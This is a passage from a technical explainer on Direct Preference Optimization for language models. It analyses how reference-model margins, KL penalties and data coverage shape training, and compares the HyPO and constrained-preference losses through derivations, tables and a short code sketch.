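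The problem is less severe for a neural network because it does not fit each pair in isolation. Suppose the data contain 100 similar pairs of a detailed and a brief answer, with 70 labels for the detailed answer and 30 for the brief one. As long as the network cannot distinguish these pairs, the opposing gradients balance at a finite margin, just as they would with many labels on one pair. Once it has learnt to distinguish them, it can fit each label separately and the balance disappears, so the KL penalty in DPO constrains the policy only to the extent that the network cannot memorise its training data.

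The margin can also grow without the chosen response becoming more probable. According to Yang and colleagues' summary of *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2024), DPO's implicit rewards tend towards infinite magnitude, and the trained policy often gives even the preferred responses a probability near zero.

Azar and colleagues proposed IPO, the squared loss described in the previous section, as a remedy. Its finite target restores a real restraint, but Chen and colleagues point out that the optimum would rank every pair correctly only if 1/(2τ), the distance of the target above Δref, exceeded the largest reference error in the dataset. Covering errors of two standard deviations in Yang and colleagues' data would require a τ of about 0.005, and every other pair would then get the same increase of 93 nats. Chen and colleagues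 suggest using a separate margin for each pair instead.

### Responses outside the data

RLHF's KL penalty applies to anything the policy might write, because it averages over the policy's own responses. During training, DPO evaluates only the responses in the dataset and never samples from the policy. Song, Swamy and colleagues analyse the drawbacks of training this way in *The Importance of Online Data* (2024).

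Song and colleagues' central concept is coverage. They prove that DPO needs a reference model with global coverage to guarantee a policy close to the optimum. A reference model has global coverage if, for some constant C, it gives every response a probability of at least 1/C, or equivalently, if no policy can make any response more than C times as probable as the reference does.

For example, a prompt might have three possible responses, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. With β = 1 and 70% of people preferring the first response to the second, the optimal probabilities are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. A policy with probabilities of 0.07, 0.03 and 0.9 has the same margin between the first two responses, so its DPO loss on that pair is identical. But its KL divergence from the reference is infinite, because it produces the third response 90% of the time and the reference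 never does.

Song and colleagues' Proposition 4.1 is stronger than this. They assume that DPO learns the reward of each covered response almost exactly, not only the difference between the two. Even then, a small error can leave the third response with some probability, and the KL penalty on that response makes the RLHF objective minus infinity.

Real language models give every string some probability, so the divergence is always finite. But the smallest probabilities for long responses are tiny, so C is huge and the divergence can still be very large. If the reference gave the third response a probability of e⁻²⁰⁰, the policy in the example would have a KL divergence of about 180 nats, compared with a reward difference of 0.85 between the first two responses. Song and colleagues prove a guarantee for DPO under global coverage, but their bound on the shortfall from the optimum grows in proportion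 to C and is useless at such values.

RLHF needs only bounded rewards to limit the policy's KL divergence from the reference. If the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, a policy that optimises the objective has a divergence of at most 2R/β. The reference itself incurs no KL penalty, and no other policy can exceed its expected reward by more than 2R, so a policy with a larger penalty would score below the reference on the objective. With R = 1, the bound is 20 nats at β = 0.1 and 200 at β = 0.01.

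Song and colleagues tested the idea on summaries of Reddit posts, comparing DPO with their own variant, Hybrid Preference Optimization, which samples responses from the policy during training and penalises the KL divergence on those samples. (Yuan and colleagues' Hybrid-DPO, which has the same abbreviation, is a different method.) For Pythia-2.8B, the divergence after one pass over the data was 69 nats with DPO and 49 with the added penalty. The win rate, judged by GPT-4, rose from 44.4% to 50.5%. For Pythia-1.4B, the divergence fell from 45 nats to 27 and the win rate rose from 42.2% to 46.4%.

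An additional penalty would reduce the divergence even if DPO's own regularisation worked perfectly, so the lower divergence is weak evidence by itself. The rise in win rate is stronger evidence, because it suggests that much of the divergence under DPO was not improving the summaries. In a longer, five-pass run, the variant also stayed closer to the reference model on validation prompts.

Moving away from the data is not always harmful. A network scores responses using features that many responses share, so training on mediocre responses can teach it something about better ones. Song and colleagues construct a linear model in which DPO raises the probability of the best response, which is not in the dataset, without raising the probability of any response that is. In such a case the data need to cover only the features, which is far easier than covering every string. They do not claim that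 this always happens.

The coverage result also matters for proposals to change Δref in the loss. DPO's loss does not directly control responses outside the data, so changing Δref cannot remove such control. The change can still increase the drift indirectly, because stronger updates on pessimistic pairs also change the probabilities of other responses.

Even if the KL penalty were fully enforced, a policy could keep its KL divergence bounded while making one response enormously more likely than the reference does, because the divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio. Suppose a policy gives one response a probability of 10%, which is e¹⁰⁰ times the reference's probability, and otherwise follows the reference. Its KL divergence is only about 10 nats.

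Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that KL is too weak a penalty for this reason, and they add a chi-squared divergence, which averages the probability ratio itself rather than its logarithm. With ρ = π(y|x)/πref(y|x), their loss has ρ + log ρ where DPO has log ρ. The added term sharply limits how much the optimum raises the probability of rare responses with high rewards. Suppose one response keeps its reference probability and another earns 0.85 more reward. At β = 0.1, the optimum under KL alone makes the second response about 4,800 times as probable as under the reference. Adding the chi-squared term reduces that factor to about 7.5.

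Like IPO's finite target, this protection means that the optimum overturns fewer of the reference model's errors. In the example, the margin between the two responses rises by only 2 nats instead of 8.5. The increase is smaller for any pair with different rewards, because ρ now accounts for part of the reward difference, leaving less for log ρ.

### What still holds the policy back

When each pair has only one preference label, DPO's loss would push every margin towards infinity if training ran forever and the network could fit all the labels. Real runs end early, and the reference model's influence lies in how far each pair's margin has moved by then.

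The simplified model from the previous section, in which each pair trains in isolation, makes this influence visible. Since the weight depends only on the relative margin, which starts at zero, all pairs advance in step. At any moment

Δθ = Δref + u

where u is the same for every pair and grows with training. The optimum has the same form, with log(α/(1 − α))/β in the place of u. If training at β = 0.1 stops when u reaches 8.5, each pair is where the RLHF optimum would put it if 70% of people agreed with the label. Early stopping thus stands in for the missing KL penalty, but it is a crude substitute, because a pair on which 55% of people agree gets the same increase as one on which 99% agree.

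A reference-free loss divides updates between pairs differently. Consider one pair with Δref = −40 and another with Δref = +40. By the time DPO has moved the policy's margins on these pairs to −20 and +60 at β = 0.1, a reference-free loss with the same β and learning rate would have moved them to about +12 and +41. DPO preserves the 80-nat gap between the pairs, while the reference-free loss cuts it to about 30 by moving mainly the pair that the policy ranks wrongly. On single-label pairs, Δref still regularises mostly this allocation of updates.

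Pairs in a real network share weights and do not all progress at the same rate, but Chen and colleagues' experiments show that the reference model's rankings persist in a similar way. At the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, the pairs the policy ranked correctly tended to be those the reference had already ranked correctly. In a run with Pythia-2.8B, fewer than 10% of the training pairs that started with the wrong ranking had changed to the right one.

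The flip rate alone doesn't establish Chen and colleagues' conclusion that training ends far from DPO's theoretical optimum, though they may be right. Under the rough assumptions made earlier, even the optimum at β = 0.1 would correct only about 14% of pessimistic pairs. The share it would correct in their run depends on β, the spread of the reference margins and how many people would agree with each label. The dataset doesn't record that agreement.

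The optimum also gives a reason to stop training at the lowest validation loss. The policy cannot memorise the labels of pairs outside its training set. If its relative margins on those pairs grow too large, the pairs whose labels contradict the margins add heavily to the validation loss. The validation loss can therefore reach a minimum at finite margins, even though the training loss has no such minimum.

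The coefficient β affects this process less directly than its role in the RLHF objective suggests, because an adaptive optimiser such as AdamW largely cancels the constant factor β in the gradient. Changing β should therefore have little effect until β(Δθ − Δref) approaches 1 for many pairs, which takes a relative margin of 10 at β = 0.1 but 100 at β = 0.01. In a short run at the smaller value, most pairs may never reach that margin. The learning rate and the number of steps then mostly determine how close the policy stays to the reference.

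The starting weights matter under any of these losses. Even without a reference term in the loss, a policy initialised from the reference model begins with that model's margins and everything else it learnt before preference training. Chen and colleagues found signs that staying near these weights helps. They followed Pythia-2.8B through one pass of DPO and had GPT-4 judge 500 of its responses at various checkpoints. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the weights were still close to where they started. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell.

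The test loss was still declining when this happened, so a developer who used it to decide when to stop would have trained for too long. Chen and colleagues speculate that continuing to widen the margins damages abilities the model acquired in pretraining.

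## Measurements: how often references prefer the rejected response

Whether premature satisfaction matters in practice depends on how many pairs have a negative reference margin and on how large those margins are. In 2024, Chen and colleagues tested ten models that could serve as DPO references, from GPT-2 (2019) to Gemma 7B (2024), all small and old by current standards. They drew 1,000 random examples from each of six preference datasets, using the test split where one existed, and checked which response had the higher probability under each model.

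They published the results as ranking accuracies. A tie counts as correct, so the share of pessimistic pairs is 100% minus the accuracy. The table gives the lowest and highest share among the ten models. One column uses the total log-probability of each response, as DPO does, and the other uses the average log-probability per token.

| Dataset | Responses and labels | Pessimistic pairs, total log-probability | Pessimistic pairs, average per token |
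|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness conversations (test) | chatbot replies, crowdworkers | 53.3–54.5% | 47.1–50.5% |
| Stanford Human Preferences (test) | Reddit comments, upvotes | 75.2–76.6% | 55.1–59.4% |
| Stanford Human Preferences (training) | Reddit comments, upvotes | 64.4–64.9% | 40.7–43.7% |
| AlpacaFarm (validation) | answers to instructions, four raters | 57.9–59.8% | 45.5–50.2% |
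| Synthetic Instruct GPT-J Pairwise (training) | model answers, synthetic preferences | 21.1–34.1% | 5.7–18.5% |

By total log-probability, most pairs are pessimistic for all ten models in every dataset except the synthetic one. A sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the references do slightly worse than chance on Anthropic's conversations and far worse on Reddit comments. The two Reddit splits differ by 11 points, much more than any two models do on either split.

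The remaining two datasets, UltraFeedback and a collection of Stack Exchange answers, can have more than two responses per prompt. For these, Chen and colleagues count an example as correct only if the model ranks all the responses in the right order. UltraFeedback has four responses per prompt, so a random order is correct 4.2% of the time (1 in 24). The reference models were correct 1.3% to 1.7% of the time, which is worse than chance, but these figures can't be converted into the share of pairs in which the reference prefers the rejected response.

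### How much of this is length

GPT-2 is far weaker than Mistral 7B, yet the ten models' shares on Anthropic's conversations lie within 1.2 points of one another. The most likely reason is response length, which is nearly the same for every model. Suppose a chosen response has 150 tokens with an average log-probability of −1.0, and the rejected one has 100 tokens with an average of −1.2. The totals are −150 and −120, so Δref is −30, although the chosen response is more probable per token. Such a margin will usually have the same sign under a weak model as under a strong one.

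Averaging per token lowers the pessimistic share on the Reddit training split from about 65% to between 41% and 44%. On AlpacaFarm and Anthropic's conversations, the share ends up close to half. These net changes understate the role of length, because some pairs move the other way, from positive to negative, when the chosen response is shorter. The average can also favour the longer response, because later tokens have more context and are often easier to predict.

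A negative margin has the same effect on the gradient weight whatever its cause. DPO's loss uses total log-probabilities, so a margin of −30 due entirely to length shrinks the weight as much as one due to bad content. The cause does matter when a developer is deciding whether the ranking needs reversing.

Chen and colleagues print a few extreme cases from Anthropic's conversations, with Pythia-2.8B as the model. In the most pessimistic case, Δref is −457.6. The user has just said they will check a VPN service on a review site. The chosen response is a long paragraph of advice on comparing VPNs, and the rejected response is "You're welcome." Almost any paragraph would have a lower total log-probability than those two words. The label is also debatable, since a short acknowledgement is a reasonable reply to someone who is ending a conversation.

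Their examples from the other end of the scale should be used with caution. One has a reference margin of +675.9 and a five-word rejected response, "What is a twice-baked potato?" That margin would require each token of the question to have a probability of around e⁻⁷⁰, which isn't credible for a language model. Either the printed text is incomplete or the number is wrong.

### UltraFeedback with newer references

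Yuan and colleagues made a more recent count in 2026, on the full training split of UltraFeedback in its paired form. They computed Δref from total log-probabilities under three references built from Llama-3-8B: the pretrained model, a version with supervised fine-tuning on conversations, and a version they trained further with SimPO, a reference-free loss (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024).

The stronger references were pessimistic less often, but about 45% of pairs, or 27,000 of roughly 61,000, still had a negative margin under the SimPO model. Yuan and colleagues conclude that a better reference cannot remove the problem, and the count supports this conclusion, but only for these three models.

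The 45% is based on total log-probabilities, whereas SimPO's loss uses the average per token, so the SimPO model may rank some of the 27,000 pairs correctly by the measure it trained on. However, the usual SimPO recipe trains on UltraFeedback, so this model had probably already seen the pairs, and a reference that had never trained on them might well do worse.

### The size of the margins at common values of β

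The effect on the gradient depends on β|Δref|, but a count of negative margins doesn't distinguish a margin of −1 from one of −100. Yang and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 46.69, which allows a rough estimate of the typical size. If reference margins are normally distributed around zero with that standard deviation, the median negative margin is about −31.5.

| β | β\|Δref\| for the median pessimistic pair | Its weight at the tie | Pessimistic pairs with a weight below 0.1 at the tie |
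|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.15 | 0.04 | 64% |
| 0.01 | 0.315 | 0.42 | practically none |

If the reference preferred the rejected response in 45% of pairs, then at β = 0.1 more than a quarter of all pairs would lose at least four fifths of their initial gradient weight before the policy ranked them correctly. At β = 0.01, the same share would be mostly harmless.

Real margins probably have heavier tails than a normal distribution. The VPN pair, which comes from another model and dataset, would lie almost ten standard deviations below zero. Its weight at the tie would be about 0.01 even at β = 0.01. A dataset can contain a few such pairs even if the typical pair has no difficulty.

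### What DPO does to the ranking

If DPO reliably reversed the reference's errors, models trained with it should rank pairs much better than the models they started from. Chen and colleagues tested four preference-tuned chat models, whose ranking accuracies were mostly below 60%, again with the synthetic dataset as the main exception. Two of the four can be compared before and after tuning, because their direct predecessors are among the ten references.

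| Ranking accuracy (total log-probability) | Zephyr-7B, SFT → DPO | Tulu-2-7B, SFT → DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's conversations (test) | 46.2% → 46.5% | 46.7% → 46.1% |
| Stanford Human Preferences (test) | 23.5% → 23.4% | 23.4% → 23.4% |
| AlpacaFarm (validation) | 41.5% → 42.1% | 41.9% → 42.1% |

These differences are all smaller than one percentage point. We can infer little from them about pairs a model has trained on, because many of the open models come without a record of their training data.

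Chen and colleagues therefore also trained GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's conversations, with three random seeds per model. They followed 1,000 of the training pairs and sorted them by whether the reference and the current policy ranked them correctly. The loss fell and the relative margin rose steadily in every group except the pairs that the policy had come to rank wrongly, but rankings hardly changed. The flip rate in the Pythia-2.8B run was under 10%, which adds at most about five points to ranking accuracy if a little over half of the pairs start out wrong, as the table of references suggests. Pairs that went from right to wrong reduce that gain. Their plot of individual pairs at the lowest validation loss also confirms that a pair's loss is a poor guide to whether the policy ranks it correctly.

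These results show that wrong rankings persist, but fading gradients need not be the reason. Most of the GPT-2 and Pythia runs reached their best checkpoint after a single pass, and the extreme examples suggest another cause too. The three most pessimistic pairs in the paper had average losses of 3.05, 2.2 and 0.95 at the best checkpoint, all above the starting value of 0.693, so the policy had moved further towards the rejected response. This happened even though DPO's signal on these pairs had grown stronger, with corresponding gradient weights of about 0.95, 0.89 and 0.61.

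A plausible explanation is that updates on other pairs outweighed the updates on the pair itself. Chen and colleagues note that DPO can lower the probability of both chosen and rejected responses. If every token loses a similar amount, a long response loses more in total than a short one. The β of the run in the VPN example isn't stated, but taking β = 0.1 as an illustration, a loss of 3.05 would mean that the policy margin had dropped by 30 nats. A decline of 0.15 nats per token over 200 extra tokens would be enough to cause that. Three hand-picked pairs can't show how common this is, but they do show that the gradient doesn't always fade when Δref is very negative.

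Even small ranking errors in the reference model could persist. One of three pairs that the paper presents as easy to flip had a reference margin of only −0.26, yet its average loss was 0.86, too high for a correct ranking.

### The gap to the ideal accuracy

The gap Chen and colleagues found on AlpacaFarm between trained models and the KL-regularised optimum is narrower with per-token averages than with totals. With totals, Zephyr-7B-DPO has an accuracy of 42%, while the optimum's median over five values of β is 99%. With averages, the figures are 54% and 98%. Across all four models and both measures, the gap to the median ranges from 19 to 59 percentage points.

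The 99% figure is difficult to reconcile with the formula behind it. The five values of β are 0.01, 0.1, 1, 5 and 10. A larger β keeps the optimum closer to the reference, so the lowest accuracy, 90% for Zephyr, should correspond to β = 10. At that value, even a unanimous preference among the four raters, which enters the calculation as odds of about 1,000 to 1, can correct a reference error of at most log(1000)/10, or 0.69 nats. The reference ranks about 41% of pairs correctly, so reaching 90% would require nearly half of all pairs to have a reference margin between −0.69 and zero.

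This is very unlikely for whole responses, whose margins typically run to tens of nats. The corresponding minimum of 86% is believable for per-token averages, where a difference of 0.69 is large. The figures for total log-probabilities may therefore contain an error of scale, and 99% is an unreliable benchmark. A substantial gap, though of uncertain size, probably remains at the values of β that developers use, because at β = 0.1 a unanimous verdict can correct an error of 69 nats.

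### Reward order and likelihood order

Meng and colleagues compared two ways of ranking a pair after DPO, by implicit reward and by probability. According to Yuan and colleagues, the two rankings agreed only about 50% of the time. Meng and colleagues treat this as a reason to train on the policy's own likelihoods.

The figure follows almost automatically from the measurements above, so it does not show that DPO learnt nothing. The two orders disagree exactly when Δθ lies between zero and Δref. Suppose half of the pairs are pessimistic, training raises the policy margin on 70% of the pairs in each half, and no ranking flips. The orders then agree on the 70% of non-pessimistic pairs whose margin rose and on the 30% of pessimistic pairs whose margin fell. Together these make up 50% of the data, and would do so whatever percentage replaced 70%. The agreement rate is therefore consistent with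 many pessimistic pairs and few flips, but it is weak evidence about how well DPO learnt the preferences.

### Wrong labels and the quality of the output

Some negative margins will come from bad labels. In one of the pairs that Chen and colleagues list as easy to flip, a user asks whether Austria is a good place for a holiday. The rejected response only repeats the question, while the chosen one asks permission to ask some questions and then advises the user to think about them first. Neither answer is useful, so it would be unwise to read much into which one a model makes more probable.

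*Clear Preferences Leave Traces* (2025), which uses Llama-3-8B as the reference on UltraFeedback, reports clearer preferences among pairs with a larger gap in average log-probability per token. This gives some reason to think that large margins are not mainly close calls. But the paper uses the absolute value of the gap, which mixes pairs that the reference ranks correctly with pairs that it ranks wrongly. If the pattern holds for both groups, strongly negative per-token margins are mostly real errors by the reference. Confirming this would require analysing the negative margins separately. AlpacaFarm has four ratings per pair, which would allow a similar check by comparing how often raters disagree on pessimistic pairs and on the rest.

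Ranking accuracy doesn't measure output quality, even when the preference labels are correct. Chen and colleagues point out that a model could rank preference pairs with excellent accuracy and still write poor text. In their own DPO run, the win rate eventually fell while ranking accuracy kept rising, which partly supports this point. Low ranking accuracy therefore does not prove that DPO failed to improve a model's answers.

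### Pairs sampled from the policy itself

Most of these counts test a reference model on responses written by other models or by people. The responses in Anthropic's dataset come from Anthropic's models, and those in Stanford Human Preferences come from Reddit users. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) describes how the paired version of UltraFeedback is built. Each prompt has four completions from various open and proprietary models. The one with the highest overall score becomes the chosen response, and a random one of the other three becomes the rejected response.

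Pessimistic pairs would still occur if both responses were sampled from the reference. If the two samples are independent and the label is unrelated to their probabilities, the chosen response is less probable half the time. If raters also favour longer answers, the share of pessimistic pairs should exceed half. The margins might be smaller than with outside text, since samples from one model tend to have similar average log-probabilities per token, but differences in length would still contribute to them.

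The reference could prefer the rejected response more often in pairs that combine a stronger model's answer with the policy's own mistake. A model usually gives its own samples a higher probability per token than it gives another model's text, which lowers Δref when its own sample is the rejected response. In September 2026, Cai and colleagues measured the average log-probability per token of rejected responses from several sources for 24,248 prompts, using the exact model that served as the DPO reference. These averages don't include the chosen responses, so they can't be used to count pessimistic pairs.

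One of their experiments, with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, does contain a way to deal with the length problem. They selected rejected responses with higher or lower reference probability from the same pool, and kept a prompt only if the alternatives passed the same fraction of unit tests and differed in length by at most 32 tokens. Applying a similar length limit to the chosen and rejected responses of each pair would show how many negative margins remain when length can explain little of them.

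## Theory: losses that clip or correct the reference margin

In DPO, a pair's gradient weight depends on how far the policy margin has risen above Δref. A developer who wants the weight to stay high until the policy ranks the pair correctly can replace Δref with a larger number on pessimistic pairs and keep the rest of the loss unchanged. Several recent losses do this in some form, but they differ in how they choose the number and how much of the reference model's influence they keep.

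### Clipping at zero

Hybrid-DPO (HyPO), the method of Yuan and colleagues, makes the smallest change. It replaces Δref with the larger of Δref and a threshold γ:

−log σ(β(Δθ − max(Δref, γ)))

With the default γ = 0, a pair that the reference ranks correctly keeps its DPO loss. A pessimistic pair gets the loss it would have if the reference assigned both responses the same probability.

Because σ is an increasing function, the maximum can move outside it. At γ = 0 the gradient weight is

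σ(−β(Δθ − max(Δref, 0))) = max(σ(−β(Δθ − Δref)), σ(−βΔθ))

This weight is the larger of DPO's weight and the reference-free weight, and the loss on each pair is likewise the larger of the two losses. The table again uses the pair with Δref = −40.

| Policy margin Δθ | DPO weight, β = 0.1 | HyPO weight, β = 0.1 | DPO weight, β = 0.01 | HyPO weight, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 (start) | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
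| −20 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 0 (tie) | 0.018 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Clipping raises the weight on pessimistic pairs from the first step, before DPO's weight has begun to fade. At β = 0.01 it multiplies the weight by 1.2 at the start and by 1.25 at the tie, so it acts almost like a constant multiplier on these pairs. If HyPO beats DPO at that value, the extra weight may have helped, but the result is weak evidence about whether fading was the problem.

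Yuan and colleagues argue that the reference is a useful anchor on the pairs it ranks correctly, and that HyPO keeps it for those pairs. The anchor does help to restore a margin that has shrunk. Suppose a pair has Δref = +40 and updates on other pairs reduce the policy margin to 20. At β = 0.1, the weight under both DPO and HyPO rises to 0.88, whereas the reference-free weight is only 0.12. But the anchor doesn't stop the policy from widening a margin that is already large. At the start of training, the same pair has a weight of 0.5 under HyPO and 0.018 under a reference-free loss.

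HyPO therefore always pushes a pair at least as hard as DPO or the reference-free loss would. In the earlier comparison of two isolated pairs that start at −40 and +40, HyPO would take the policy margins to about +12 and +60 in the same time. The two margins would move a total of 72 nats, compared with 40 under DPO and 53 under the reference-free loss. An adaptive optimiser would reduce this difference, but clipping is a strange choice if the main aim is to stay close to the reference.

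### The smooth version, the code and an extra margin

Yuan and colleagues also give a version without the sharp corner at γ. It replaces max(Δref, γ) with

γ + (1/α) log(1 + exp(α(Δref − γ)))

The function log(1 + eᶻ), called softplus, is close to zero for very negative z and close to z for large positive z. The constant α sets how sharp the bend is, and as α grows, the expression approaches the hard maximum. This α is not the share of raters that Chen and colleagues call α.

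The softplus version is meant for developers who want a smooth objective, but the hard version is already smooth in the policy margin, because Δref is constant for each pair and no gradient passes through the maximum. The softplus changes only the constant, by at most (log 2)/α. This is 0.07 nats at α = 10 and 0.69 at α = 1, and even the larger shift changes a gradient weight by less than 0.02 at β = 0.1. The slightly lower benchmark scores that Yuan and colleagues report for α = 1 are therefore more likely to be noise than an effect of the smoothing.

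In code, HyPO needs one new line:

```
policy_margin = logp_policy(chosen) - logp_policy(rejected)
ref_margin    = logp_ref(chosen) - logp_ref(rejected)

target = max(ref_margin, gamma)      # DPO: target = ref_margin
# smooth: target = gamma + softplus(alpha * (ref_margin - gamma)) / alpha

loss = -log_sigmoid(beta * (policy_margin - target - h))
```

The last line contains an optional constant h, which Yuan and colleagues call a home advantage margin. It raises the target by the same amount on every pair. They set h to 10 in their main experiments and to 0 in the controlled comparison with DPO. On a pair with a positive reference margin, h = 10 raises the initial weight from 0.5 to 0.73 at β = 0.1, but only to 0.52 at β = 0.01. Comparing HyPO at h = 10 with DPO, which has no such term, therefore tests the combined effect of h and clipping.

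### A bonus for the correct ranking

Yang and colleagues start from the objective and derive a loss from it. Their Constrained Preference Optimization adds a bonus to the RLHF objective for preferring the chosen responses in the dataset:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ πref) + λ E[Δπ]

Here Δπ is the policy's margin on a pair, the last average is over the preference data, and λ > 0 sets the size of the bonus. Yang and colleagues write γ for λ, which is easy to confuse with HyPO's threshold. Despite the method's name, the objective imposes no strict constraint, because a policy can still rank a pair wrongly and miss the bonus.

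For a prompt with one pair, setting the derivative with respect to each response's probability to zero gives

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/πref(y|x)) − β + c(y)/π(y|x) − ν = 0

The constant c(y) is λ for the chosen response, −λ for the rejected one and 0 for all others, and ν keeps the probabilities summing to one. The fraction comes from differentiating the logarithm in the bonus. Subtracting the equation for the rejected response from the one for the chosen response removes ν:

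β(Δπ − Δref) = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) + λ(1/π(y⁺|x) + 1/π(y⁻|x))

The remaining steps follow DPO. Solving for the difference in reward and putting it into the Bradley–Terry model produces a loss, except that the reciprocals contain the policy's own probabilities and would shift during training. Yang and colleagues replace them with the reference's probabilities:

−log σ(β(Δθ − Δref) − λ(1/πref(y⁺|x) + 1/πref(y⁻|x)))

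The new term acts as a target margin, because the weight now falls to 0.5 only when Δθ exceeds Δref by that term divided by β.

The objective has a problem even before any approximation, because its bonus contains −λ log π(y⁻|x), which grows without limit as the rejected response's probability goes to zero. The KL penalty can't prevent this because it is an average over the responses the policy generates, so a response the policy has stopped generating adds almost nothing to it. Suppose a prompt has two responses with equal rewards, each with a probability of 0.5 under the reference, and let β = 0.1 and λ = 0.01. If the policy gives the rejected response a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the bonus is 10 and the KL penalty is 0.07. Lowering that probability to e⁻²⁰⁰⁰ raises the bonus to 20, while the penalty stays at 0.07.

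The objective therefore has no maximum for any positive λ. Yang and colleagues call the objective strictly concave, which would guarantee a unique optimum, but the term −λ log π(y⁻|x) is convex. The equation with the reciprocals can at best describe a local maximum, and when the rejected response is improbable, it can do so only if λ is less than about β π(y⁻|x).

### The size of the reciprocals

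A response with a log-probability of −200 has a reciprocal probability of e²⁰⁰, or about 10⁸⁷. With the λ = 0.25 that Yang and colleagues used in their main experiments, their formula, taken literally, would subtract more than 10⁸⁶ inside the sigmoid, where the DPO term is usually below 10. In 32-bit arithmetic, the reciprocal would overflow for any response with a log-probability below about −90.

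Even with enough precision, the gradient weight would stay at 1 throughout training for every pair of ordinary length, so neither Δref nor the policy's progress would affect the update. This is the unweighted method that could make the language model degenerate in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments.

The correction also doesn't single out pessimistic pairs, because the sum of the two reciprocals stays the same when the chosen and rejected responses swap places. A pair with Δref = −40 and its mirror image with Δref = +40 therefore get equal margins. The term is large when either response has a low probability, which mostly reflects the response's length. Yang and colleagues call such pairs hard and consider the larger margin a self-correcting feature.

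Their theory asks for a far smaller λ than they used. The bound on the error from replacing π with πref assumes that

λ ≤ β · pmin · exp(−2R/β)/(2e)

where pmin is the lowest reference probability of any response in the data and R bounds the rewards. If pmin is e⁻²⁰⁰ and β is 0.1, λ can be at most about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸⁹ even when R is zero. Yang and colleagues call the condition mild and note that λ is typically much smaller than β, but 0.25 is larger than 0.1.

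The experiments must have used some other scale, because Yang and colleagues' benchmark scores rose noticeably when λ went from 0.10 to 0.25, which couldn't happen if the weight were 1 at both values. Their printed algorithm computes the unscaled reciprocals, but the implementation may use the average log-probability per token. A 200-token response with a total of −200 has an average of −1 and a reciprocal of e, or 2.7. Two such responses give a term of about 1.4 at λ = 0.25, which raises the target by about 14 nats at β = 0.1.

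The other candidate is a simplified version in the appendix, which uses a constant 2λ′ for every pair. Yang and colleagues call this the most practical form in one place and recommend the full version in another. It would probably explain their Theorem 5.2, where the term is 2λ/β and contains no probabilities:

(1/β) · loss → max(0, Δref + 2λ/β − Δθ) as β → ∞

As written, the theorem cannot be right, because the limit as β goes to infinity can't depend on β. For a constant margin, 2λ/β vanishes and the target is Δref, as in DPO. The term stays nonzero in the limit only if the margin grows in proportion to β.

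At finite β, a constant margin does raise the target, by 5 nats when λ′ = 0.25 and β = 0.1. For the pair with Δref = −40, this would raise the weight at the tie only from 0.018 to 0.029, too little to prevent premature satisfaction. The constant margin would therefore barely help a strongly pessimistic pair at the λ that Yang and colleagues report, whereas the literal formula overwhelms every pair.

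They also prove that a sufficiently large λ makes the loss's optimal policy prefer every chosen response. This guarantee does not distinguish the loss from DPO when each pair has a single label, because the optimum of DPO's loss then lies at an infinite Δθ and also prefers every chosen response. The two losses differ in how quickly training reaches that preference.

### From a hard constraint back to clipping

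Yang and colleagues' other loss, E-CPOC, begins with a real constraint:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ πref), subject to Δπ ≥ γ for every pair in the data

Here γ > 0 is the smallest acceptable margin. For one pair, there are two cases. If the ordinary KL-regularised optimum already has a margin of at least γ, the constraint changes nothing. Otherwise the best policy has a margin of exactly γ, since moving further would give up more of the original objective than necessary. Together,

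Δopt = max(Δref + (r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))/β, γ)

This derivation also contains reciprocal probabilities, but they are multiplied by the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, which measures how strongly the constraint acts on the solution. The multiplier takes the value that makes the margin equal γ, so its product with the reciprocals is simple and has no factor of 10⁸⁷.

The size of the push still depends on the unknown difference in reward. Yang and colleagues set that difference to zero, which gives the largest correction that any positive difference could require, Φ = max(0, γ − Δref). They then smooth it with a softplus:

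Φ = (1/τ) log(1 + exp(τ(γ − Δref)))

The E-CPOC loss is

−log σ(β(Δθ − Δref − Φ))

The quantity subtracted from Δθ is Δref + Φ. Without smoothing, this is Δref + max(0, γ − Δref), which equals max(Δref, γ), so the loss is HyPO's. The smooth versions are identical as well. For any z, log(1 + eᶻ) = z + log(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Setting z = τ(γ − Δref) gives

Δref + Φ = Δref + (γ − Δref) + (1/τ) log(1 + exp(τ(Δref − γ)))

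= γ + (1/τ) log(1 + exp(τ(Δref − γ)))

This is HyPO's smoothed margin with τ in the place of α. With Δref = −3, γ = 0 and α = τ = 1, both formulas give 0.049. (In Yuan and colleagues' code, a variable called tau stands for 1/α, so a developer who copies Yang and colleagues' τ into it must invert the value first.)

Two groups arrived at the same loss, one by correcting a weakened gradient and the other by constraining the RLHF objective. Yang and colleagues list the lack of experiments with E-CPOC as a limitation. Yuan and colleagues' experiments provide some of the missing evidence, at γ = 0. So does a baseline that Yang and colleagues trained to show the advantage of Constrained Preference Optimization. This baseline clips Δref to be non-negative, which makes it the limit of E-CPOC for large τ and γ = 0.

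The constrained objective motivates clipping, but the two are less closely linked than the paper's term "equivalence" suggests. DPO works because we can recover the difference in reward from the optimal policy. Once the constraint binds, the optimal margin is γ whatever the difference in reward is, so we can no longer recover that difference from the policy. Setting it to zero avoids the problem but changes the optimum.

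For the pair with Δref = −40, 70% agreement, β = 0.1 and γ close to zero, the constrained objective has its optimum at a margin of about 0. Yang and colleagues' formula for the optimum of E-CPOC gives 8.5. They prove a one-sided bound, that the E-CPOC optimum is never below the constrained optimum.

They also require γ to be at least the absolute value of the most negative reference margin in the dataset. In a dataset containing Chen and colleagues' VPN pair, γ would have to be at least 457.6. Nearly every pair would then have the same target, and the reference would have almost no effect on the loss. The requirement is unnecessary because, by their own formula, the optimal margin is max(Δref, γ) plus a positive term, so it is above zero even at γ = 0.

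### Clipping when labels disagree

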